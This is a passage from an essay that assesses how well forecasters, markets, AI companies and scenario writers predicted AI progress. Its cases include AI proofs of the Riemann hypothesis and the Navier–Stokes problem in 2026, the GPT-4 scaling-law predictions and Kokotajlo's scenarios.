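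Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as a claim that all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single "critical line". OpenAI proved that none lies more than 3/8 away from it, which limits the error in the count of primes up to n to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, the October result allows an error of about 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis allows about 10⁸. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Aaronson writes that this weaker result already had most of a full proof's consequences for number theory.

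The full proof followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified it. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes Alpöge's own timeline, which runs from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October to a proof of a more general version on 16 November, 41 days later.

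### The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

By the autumn of 2026, forecasters had good reason to expect surprises in mathematics. The table shows what they said about the Riemann hypothesis before and around the time of the announcement.

| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Small Manifold market | 11% that AI, alone or with people, proves it by 2028 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 forecasters | Median of December 2059 |
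| February 2026 | Same Manifold market | 23% that AI, alone or with people, proves it by 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Median in the 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | Median of 2035 |
| November 2026 | Claude | 0.05% for a 40-day window |

Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, suggested 2050 after OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The 2059 date comes from a separate Metaculus question, so some of the drop to the 2040s may be because different people answered.

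The least pessimistic forecast came from *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, a market where 16 traders in February 2026 gave a 3% chance to AI alone, 20% to a collaboration between people and AI, and 75% to no proof. The traders correctly judged that a collaboration was more likely than AI working alone. A proof must be published in a prestigious journal to count, so the question may stay open for a while.

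In April 2026, traders in a second Manifold market, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, gave a probability of 3%. That forecast was better than it looks, because the question was only about OpenAI and a different company found the proof.

Claude's forecast was the most extreme. It gave 0.05% to a proof within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If a proof is equally likely to arrive on any given day until someone finds it, a 0.05% chance every 40 days means waiting about 150 years for even odds, and a 0.5% chance means waiting about 15 years. The Metaculus median of 2035 implies about 0.8%, so on this assumption Claude had described the Metaculus forecasters as wildly overconfident, when they expected a proof far too late. When Claude reviewed its errors afterwards, the largest was that it had ignored the evidence in the question,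 since a person who asks about a proof in the next 40 days may have heard that one already exists.

At least one commenter on Aaronson's blog claims to have predicted the result. He or she had bet another reader a penny that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027, and wrote after the announcement that it had been "*very* predictable". But a popular blog has many confident commenters, and those who turned out to be wrong had no reason to write in that day. Aaronson's own reply to someone at dinner the night before is more informative. Asked whether a proof was still several years off, he said nobody should be sure of such things any more. He gave no number, but he had drawn the right lesson from the October result.

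### How much of the error was staleness?

Metaculus keeps showing a forecaster's last answer until they change it, so Mowshowitz calls it slightly unfair to treat the site's 2035 forecast as what its users believed in November. He thinks they actually expected a somewhat earlier date, though nowhere near 2026.

The clearest example of a stale forecast is Metaculus' question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), about a Millennium problem. The median forecast moved from August 2035 in August 2025, with 18 forecasters, to December 2035 in June 2026, with 17. In between, AI's results in mathematics had improved enough for Manifold traders to double their price on the 129 conjectures in four months, but the Metaculus chance of a solution before 2030 had barely changed, from 26.8% to 26.5%.

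Taking the median makes this problem worse. If 17 people forecast 2035 and eight of them later revise to 2027, the median is still 2035. This is useful if the eight are unreliable, but not if they are the only ones who have kept up with the news. People also have little reason to revise a forecast that nobody will score for decades. The trader who pushed the Olympiad market down to 40% complained that even a three-year bet would mostly tie up the money.

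Some of the gap between 2035 and 2026 on this question is justified because the rule requires an AI that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years to appear. OpenAI's September proof has not settled the question.

However, outdated forecasts explain less of the surprise than they seem to, because recent forecasts were wrong too. Tao made his suggestion a month before the proof. Claude gave its 0.05% figure when asked. Brown's remark describes what OpenAI's researchers expected at the start of September, when they were about to launch the agents. The Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s to 2035 in about four months, so at least some people were paying attention, but it was still nine years too late.

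The small number of forecasters doesn't explain the direction of the error either. A median of 17 answers is noisier than a median of 250, but noise should make it too early about as often as too late. In this record, small groups gave both the latest date and some of the least pessimistic forecasts. For the Riemann hypothesis, 21 Metaculus forecasters had a median of 2059, while the 16 traders on Manifold gave a 23% chance to a proof involving AI by 2028. The ESPAI respondents, with roughly 250 answers per task in 2023, gave a date of about 2050 for a Millennium problem. Small numbers probably did harm by leaving too few people to notice that a forecast was out of date.

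### Was there a gap between exercises and discoveries?

Todd's second reason deserves the most attention because it was sensible and widely held. A contest problem has a short solution that a clever teenager can find in a few hours with known techniques. A research problem may need an idea that does not exist yet, and nobody can say in advance whether a solution is within reach. An AI might therefore become excellent at contest problems by learning from thousands of similar ones and still be unable to solve research problems.

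AI solved hard exercises and research problems at almost the same time. If the gap between them had been wide, it would have stalled after the exercises. AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025 and had solved about 40% of FrontierMath by the end of that year. It reached 94% by September 2026, when OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof.

The gap may still have been real, and OpenAI may have spent enough money to cross it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (the fragments of words a language model writes) on the Navier–Stokes problem, very roughly the length of a million books. A forecaster who pictured a chatbot answering one question at a time was picturing a much weaker system. If so, the surprise was partly about money and organisation, since hardly anyone was forecasting what 10,000 cooperating copies of a model could do.

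How much of the insight came from people is also unsettled. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on related problems, using AI tools from both companies, before a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release. But it also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. In the Riemann case, Alpöge chose the starting point, a combination of two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, but he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

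So the two proofs rule out a gap as large as the forecasts implied, though they do not show that AI could have found everything alone. If a mathematician supplies a good starting idea and the AI supplies most of the rest, the AI is still contributing a great deal of new mathematics, and the ESPAI respondents did not expect even that for a quarter of a century.

In its September effort, OpenAI attempted six Millennium problems and solved one, which also gives a rough idea of AI's limits at the time. In his October 2026 slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao notes that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, even after massive spending on computing. A forecaster who expected AI to fail on a particular famous problem in September 2026 would usually have been right.

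### Unreleased models

Neither company had released the model that found its proof, so outsiders were at a disadvantage, forecasting from weaker systems. But OpenAI's model had been in training only since late August, so the public was about two weeks behind when the company announced the result. The work on the Riemann proof that outsiders couldn't see took about six weeks.

A delay of weeks matters a great deal for a forecast that covers 40 days. It can excuse part of Claude's error, and it would excuse a trader who was wrong about a contract ending in December, but it cannot explain a forecast of 2035, let alone 2054.

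People outside the companies also had more to go on than this explanation suggests. Buckmaster and Alpöge used coding assistants extensively in their August breakthrough, and the OpenAI model they used most was GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind had announced its interest in a Millennium problem in early 2025. And OpenAI's researchers, who had access to the unreleased model, did not expect it to succeed. If forecasters had mainly lacked access to the best models, the people with access should have been much less surprised.

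### "The problem was easier than expected"

Some people responded to the Riemann proof by arguing that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought, so we can learn little about AI from the proof. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, who, like Yudkowsky, warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Soares accepted the point, but wrote that if even the Riemann hypothesis can be easier than expected, so can the discovery of "radically more efficient AI algos".

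The argument is somewhat persuasive for the Navier–Stokes problem. When a company tries six problems and solves one, the solved problem is probably the one that suited AI best. Judging AI's ability from that problem alone would overstate the ability, for the same reason that a list of famous surprises overstates how often forecasters are wrong. The argument also applies to the 722 manuscripts, since OpenAI may have tried many more problems than it solved.

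Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it as a test in advance. In 2024, for example, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it. A problem that people picked before anyone knew the answer is a much fairer sample than one picked afterwards. There is still some selection, because people had also named P versus NP as a test, and it remains open. But with only two or three problems that famous, a solution to one is much more informative than one success among hundreds of attempts.

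The proof doesn't look easy, either. Claude's written explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects other people to simplify it greatly, perhaps very soon, so the length may reflect how AI works more than how hard the problem is. If someone finds a proof of a few dozen pages, the case that the problem was easier than expected will be stronger.

More seriously, this argument would have to apply to hundreds of problems at once. A forecast of when AI will solve a problem combines a guess about how hard the problem is with a guess about how fast AI will improve. If AI solves one problem earlier than forecast, either guess could be wrong. But AI solved several hundred in one autumn, across many branches of mathematics, and the shared cause is far more likely to be that AI had improved. Luck and easiness can help explain which problems it solved, but they don't explain why it solved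 so many in such a short time.

Tao explains why AI progressed so fast in mathematics. Experts agree on what counts as a correct proof, a computer can check one, nobody has to run an experiment, and an enormous research literature is available in digital form. These conditions are ideal for training AI, so the companies put mathematics ahead of subjects that lack them. The explanation is convincing but easy to give in hindsight. Almost all of it was already true when Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021. Tao gave this explanation in the same month that he suggested 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis, so understanding why AI was good at mathematics was evidently not enough to predict what it would do the next month.

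### Overreaction: the P versus NP market

After the Riemann proof, attention moved to P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within a week, traders in real-money markets raised the implied probability that someone would settle it before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls the new price an overreaction, although he thinks the old one was too low.

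A tenfold jump is not irrational in itself. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is the old one multiplied by

P(Riemann proof | P versus NP settled before 2028) / P(Riemann proof),

where both terms describe what traders believed about a proof by November 2026 before they heard of one. The top term cannot exceed 1, so probabilities can rise tenfold only if people had given the news a chance of 10% or less. They had, and a real shock should move related forecasts a long way.

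The shock alone did not justify a price of 50%, though. If the traders had given the Riemann proof a 10% chance, the top term would have to be 1, meaning that P versus NP could not be solved before 2028 unless the Riemann hypothesis had been proved by November 2026. If they had given the proof a 5% chance, the top term would still have to be 50%. The two problems belong to different subjects and may need entirely different methods, so a top term of 20% or 30% seems more reasonable. Combined with the 5% chance, that would justify a new price of about 20% to 30%.

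The prices for different dates did not fit together either. At one point, traders gave a 16% chance that someone would settle the problem and have the result verified in the last 37 days of 2026. At a steady rate, that would imply about an 85% chance by the end of 2027, while a 50% chance by then would imply only about 6% in the first 37 days. Traders may have suspected that a company already had a proof and was about to announce it, which would justify the high short-term price. Otherwise that price was much too high. Mowshowitz thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low, so the same traders seem to have overreacted in their short-term forecasts and not reacted enough in their long-term ones.

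The traders may also have been correcting for the wrong mistake. A forecaster whose date for one problem was nine years too late will be tempted to make every other forecast earlier by a similar amount. Epoch AI's writer overcorrected in much this way on FrontierMath after o3's jump. Someone revising a forecast for P versus NP would do better to consider how much the Riemann proof reveals about that problem, as well as OpenAI's failure to solve it with 10,000 agents in September.

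## Were AI companies and forecasters of rapid progress more accurate?

OpenAI's researchers did not expect their own model to solve a Millennium problem in September 2026. More than three years earlier, the company had published a method for predicting its models' performance, but the method worked for a few technical measures and could not identify new abilities in advance. In public forecasts, company leaders usually named dates that were too early. Outside the companies, Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the best records of forecasting AI technology. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the years up to 2026 that was largely right about the technology but mostly wrong about politics.

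### Predicting a model before training it

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its *loss* is the average log score of those predictions, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company described how it predicted GPT-4's loss by training much smaller models in the same way and fitting a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the amount of computing used in training and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. Since b is negative, each tenfold increase in computing shrinks the rest of the loss by the same proportion. If b were −0.05, for example, 10,000 times as much computing would cut that part to about 63% of its earlier size.

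OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

The company also predicted scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. For this it used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing and assumed that

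−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where E is an average over problems and α and k are positive constants. A smooth curve of this kind can produce a large jump in scores. Suppose a small model solves a typical problem in 5% of attempts and k is 0.15. With a thousand times the computing, the formula gives a pass rate of about 35%. Someone who saw only those two scores might think that the model had made a sudden breakthrough.

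OpenAI registered these forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable, because pass rates are very hard to estimate when small models almost never succeed. But it means the method doesn't cover tasks that existing models cannot do at all, which are the ones most likely to surprise people.

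OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline. The advance predictions OpenAI described also did not cover exams. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10% of test takers, and GPT-4 scored in the top 10%.

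### From loss to abilities

Researchers have since tried to predict benchmark scores more generally. Multiple-choice scores have been hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that a model can give the correct option more probability than before and still choose a wrong option whose probability has risen even more.

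Forecasts also get worse when the models they are based on are too small. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of an existing model trained with more. The forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, but not when they had much less. OpenAI had made a useful forecast on HumanEval from models with a thousandth of the target's compute, probably because it had designed its training methods to behave predictably at every size.

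Methods for predicting benchmark accuracy have improved. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows directly from the amount of computing. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. But it also reports that as models grow, performance stops improving on some tasks and gets worse on others. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably. It adds that earlier methods had not been tried on difficult reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and Olympiad programming, where AI has surprised people most.

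In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) and argued that loss is the best single guide to AI progress. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) He expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

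The GPT-4 formula also doesn't predict when a model will reach a given loss. It gives the loss for a stated amount of computing and a fixed training method, so it could be perfectly accurate and still not predict a change in how fast loss falls from year to year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found such a change at OpenAI, where loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

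Loss also does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage. The table gives four of his examples, taken from the Japanese summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

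| OpenAI model | Loss after the first stage | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained heavily with reinforcement learning. A forecaster who looked only at loss would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above both.

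Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much AI progress isn't reflected in loss. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved over time, at about half the rate of the best models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, even a perfect forecast of loss would capture only about half of the progress.

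### What company leaders predicted in public

Company leaders have made much broader forecasts in interviews and essays. The table compares some of them with what had happened by early December 2026. Gizmodo reported Elon Musk's first statement, Dario Amodei's statement at Davos and Sam Altman's forecast of AGI. Altman's other two forecasts come from Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) and zeroshotpress' *The Chorus of Warnings*, and Musk's second statement comes from *2025 in AI predictions*.

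| Speaker and date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, late 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Failed |
| Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | Close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within 18 months | OpenAI solved it after 20 months |
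| Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Disputed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | True of Anthropic's own code by September 2026 |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI with novel insights in 2026 | True in mathematics |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "probably" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 | Open |
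| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence in 2025 or, "for sure", in 2026 | Not met so far |

Altman's forecast of novel insights was much better than the surveyed researchers' forecasts for mathematics. His forecast about agents is harder to score, because a statement that something "may" happen is not wrong if it doesn't happen. AI Forecast Ledger still counts the forecast as a failure.

Musk, who had already made early promises about driverless cars, has the weakest record in the table. Taken literally, "for sure" is a probability of 100%, so his log score will be infinitely bad if 2026 ends without superintelligence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models in November could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. That is very impressive, but well short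 of outperforming everyone at everything.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 10 March 2025, according to Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026). He expected AI to be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and said it might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He did not say whether he meant Anthropic's code or everyone's.

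About seven months later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, checked the forecast under the more generous reading. It estimated that AI wrote about 90% of the code on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but only around half of the code that the whole company merged into its shared software. Including scripts that were run once and thrown away brought the company-wide share closer to 90%. Amodei had said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and then, when his interviewer repeated the claim, that it was true "on many teams".

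In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, 18 months after Amodei's forecast, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic may have passed 90% some months earlier, and Redwood Research had guessed that it would do so nine to 15 months after the forecast.

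Redwood Research also roughly estimated the penalty for this error under a log score. If Amodei's "three to six months" meant a median of 4.5 months, he gave the event about a 65% chance of happening within six. It didn't happen, so his penalty is 1.5 bits. Someone who had given it a 25% chance would have a penalty of 0.4 bits, about one bit better. That is a modest loss for a single forecast, and much smaller than the superforecasters' loss on the Olympiad gold medal.

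If Amodei meant all the code that professional programmers write, the forecast was much less accurate. Anthropic's engineers have early access to its models and good reasons to use them for everything, so their habits are weak evidence of how much programmers at a bank or a hospital use AI. Anthropic's managers can also help a forecast about the company come true by encouraging staff to use AI.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI saves, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work at the companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineers are only some of the people involved, and AI research also needs computing for experiments.

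Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more useful measure, the share of the company's research and development that AI leads. It put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But the figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and outsiders have trouble checking such claims. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

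### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. In late 2025, Redwood Research proposed a test that would count the forecast as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most office jobs that people can do remotely. The Redwood writer gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

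Redwood Research then worked backwards to intermediate milestones. By September 2026, AI would have to make the company's research engineers about five times as fast and complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months. The writer himself expected progress to follow METR's existing trend, which pointed to 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026.

The real figure fell between the two but was much closer to the sceptic's. With a month of the year left, the record was 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had switched to new and harder tasks. Redwood Research suggested halving METR's figures to allow for the messier work inside a company, which would make the record about 13 hours, less than two working days. The companies' unreleased models may do better, but probably not well enough to complete tasks that take many months.

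Yet AI can already prove unsolved theorems, an ability that Amodei included in his description of powerful AI and that most researchers had thought was decades away. A forecast that bundles many abilities will count as false if AI lacks only a few of them, even if the forecast was far more accurate than anyone else's about the rest.

### Were the leaders only slightly too early?

Todd concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He writes that someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Hassabis' remark easily fits this rule of thumb if he was forecasting when the problem would be solved, not when his own company would solve it. Amodei's forecast about code fits if we take the longer end of his range and count only Anthropic's code.

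The rule is easy to satisfy, however, because an event can take three times as long as forecast and the forecast still passes. Anthropic forecast powerful AI about two years ahead, and that forecast would pass if powerful AI arrived at any time from late 2026 to early 2031. Many people who think Anthropic's forecast is absurd would be comfortable with a forecast of 2031.

The answer also depends on which quotations we choose. Three of the four failures on AI Forecast Ledger's list of loud predictions are statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. A list containing Altman's forecast of novel insights and Hassabis' remark about mathematics would make AI company leaders look prescient. They give so many interviews that anyone can assemble either list. Scoring them fairly would require a record of every dated statement each of them made over some period, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

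Company leaders also profit when investors and customers believe that AI will soon be much better. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had an incentive both to predict fast progress and to imply afterwards that he had been right. We should therefore expect leaders' predicted dates to be too early, but we can't infer by how much from their incentives alone. Unlike outsiders, they also see unreleased models and know how much computing power they have ordered. Progress in 2025 and 2026 was fast enough that their predictions were often more accurate than cautious forecasts. If progress had been slower, the same incentives would have led to much larger errors.

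Redwood Research trusts Anthropic's precise statements in technical documents but puts little weight on Amodei's offhand remarks. This seems right, and the figures for code support it. Amodei's interviews in the autumn of 2025 were confusing, while the filing a year later gave a month and a quantity.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo had no product to sell when he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. He drafted it during a weekend workshop, telling a single year-by-year story up to 2026 instead of describing a range of possibilities. Nardo (2026) goes through its main claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

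| Claim made in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then become agents that work in groups | Right |
| By 2023, AI earns enough to pay for training runs of over $100 million | Right |
| The largest training run in 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Right |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Right |
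| AI propaganda surges | Less than he feared |
| The internet splits into separate ideological versions | Wrong |
| Censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Not as he described |
| AI changes people's political views | "Probably just wrong", by his own account |

Some of the successful predictions are vague. Almost any 2026 with useful chatbots could be called the age of the AI assistant. The figure for the largest training run is better evidence, because it could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten. The order of developments in the first claim is also impressive. The notes that models write to themselves are what researchers now call chain-of-thought reasoning, and the thousands of cooperating agents that OpenAI set to work on the Millennium problems are an enormous version of his groups. In the same year, forecasters on Hypermind gave almost no probability to a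 jump in mathematics scores that came less than a year later.

All four failures concern politics and culture, and in each Kokotajlo expected more change than occurred. They all stem from his belief that AI would be very good at changing people's minds, which led him to predict the propaganda, the bubbles and the divided internet.

### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland and other colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In it, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research until, in 2027, AI systems surpass people at almost everything.

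The authors have since compared their scenario with events and estimate that the world has moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, as Todd also reports. At that rate, the world would be about two to five months behind the scenario by October 2026, 18 months after its publication. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the leading AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion, roughly 1.7 times as much. The revenue forecast was therefore too low, even though many readers had dismissed the scenario as wildly aggressive. But AI had sped up AI research by much less than the authors expected, and they now think this is partly because they overestimated the speed-up at the start. They say their largest error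 was in predicting how prominent AI would become among the public's worries.

The scenario was also wrong about China. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies and computing together by the middle of 2026, but Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The scenario was more accurate about the technical gap between the countries. It had the best Chinese models about six months behind, and a comparison based on many benchmarks puts the gap at about four months.

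The authors graded their own predictions and dropped some older ones from the latest round. But they should be judged less harshly for being behind schedule, because the scenario described the course of events they thought single most likely (the *mode*). Their median date is later, since delays can be very long while progress can be only so much faster than expected. They should therefore have expected the world to run somewhat behind the scenario.

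The most dramatic part of *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up enormously, remains untested. So far the scenario has mostly required existing trends to continue, and a good score on the earlier part is only weak evidence for the later one. The authors calculate that if events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI will be able to replace an AI company's human programmers by the middle of 2027.

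### Skill or optimism?

A forecaster who always predicts rapid change will look skilled when change is rapid. Suppose a skilled forecaster gets 80% of questions right at any time, while an optimist gets 80% right when progress is fast and 20% right when it is slow. Ten correct answers about fast-moving subjects can't distinguish the two, because both are equally likely to give them. One correct answer about a slow-moving subject multiplies the odds that a forecaster is skilled rather than optimistic by four, and one wrong answer divides those odds by four.

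By this test, the political half of Kokotajlo's first scenario counts against him, since he expected upheaval and little occurred. He could still be skilled at forecasting technology alone. Testing that would require technical questions on which progress was slow, and there are few of them. One is the speed-up of AI research, which came more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted.

But they greatly underestimated revenue, which someone who simply exaggerated everything would not have done. Optimism alone also would not have led Kokotajlo to predict the right sequence from chatbots to cooperating agents. Lifland was among those who badly underestimated mathematics scores in 2021, so he seems to have become more optimistic as the evidence came in, rather than having always been an optimist.

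In the AI Digest survey, too, Epoch AI found that the respondents who expected human-level AI soonest were not clearly better at forecasting benchmark results, even in a year of rapid progress.

Using Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario as evidence also introduces selection bias. Many people wrote about the future of AI that year, and his scenario became famous largely because so much of it came true. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was widely read before anyone could know how it would turn out.

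Nardo expects such tests to become harder. People who extrapolated straight lines on graphs did well when the main question was what AI could do, but no graph shows how voters will react to job losses or whether the US and China will negotiate. Nardo also considers *AI 2027* less precise than the 2021 scenario, even though a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead. A forecast with several possible futures may reflect uncertainty better, but it is also harder to prove wrong.

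The middle of 2027 should provide better evidence. Redwood Research's deadline for Anthropic's forecast falls then, at about the time *AI 2027* implies that AI would replace programmers at its 75% pace. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, the best public models will reach tasks of about three working weeks by July. That would be a lot of progress, but less than either forecast seems to require.

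## Which outcomes did forecasters expect that did not arrive?

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI, and the best-known early predictions were all overestimates. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. More recent overestimates have mostly been about driverless cars, jobs and public opinion, while forecasts of AI's test scores have more often been too low.

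### The promises of 1958 and 1970

Simon and Newell's chess forecast was one of four ten-year predictions in the same paper. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* notes that in 1968, when the forecast came due, the strongest chess programs were still well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years late. The University of Alberta's *ComputerChess History*, written shortly before that match, attributes the delay to early researchers badly underestimating the complexity of human thought. Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions on fast hardware, rather than by imitating human thought.

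Simon and Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem by 1968. How late the prediction came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, which would make the prediction 28 years late. But the result mattered mainly to specialists, and a person had proposed the conjecture. A stricter judge might not count the prediction as fulfilled until OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, 58 years after the deadline.

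In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. According to the article, the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, tell a joke and grease a car. Language models can now do the first two, but 48 years after 1978, the latest date in the quotation, robots are still far from doing the range of manual work an average person can do.

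Most researchers seem to have been more cautious than the boldest forecasters of the period. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that almost nobody in Donald Michie's 1972 poll expected human-level AI within ten years. People still repeat the boldest forecasts because they were so wrong, which makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

### A study of 95 predictions

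Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a larger sample of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. About a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed.

They also found little support for the joke that AI experts always predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

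A spreadsheet error led to the paper's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had read a column as "expert or not" when it recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. The supposed experts included laypeople who had relied on expert opinion, and the supposed non-experts included AI researchers who had given reasons for their dates. Some people, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again.

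| Group | Predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

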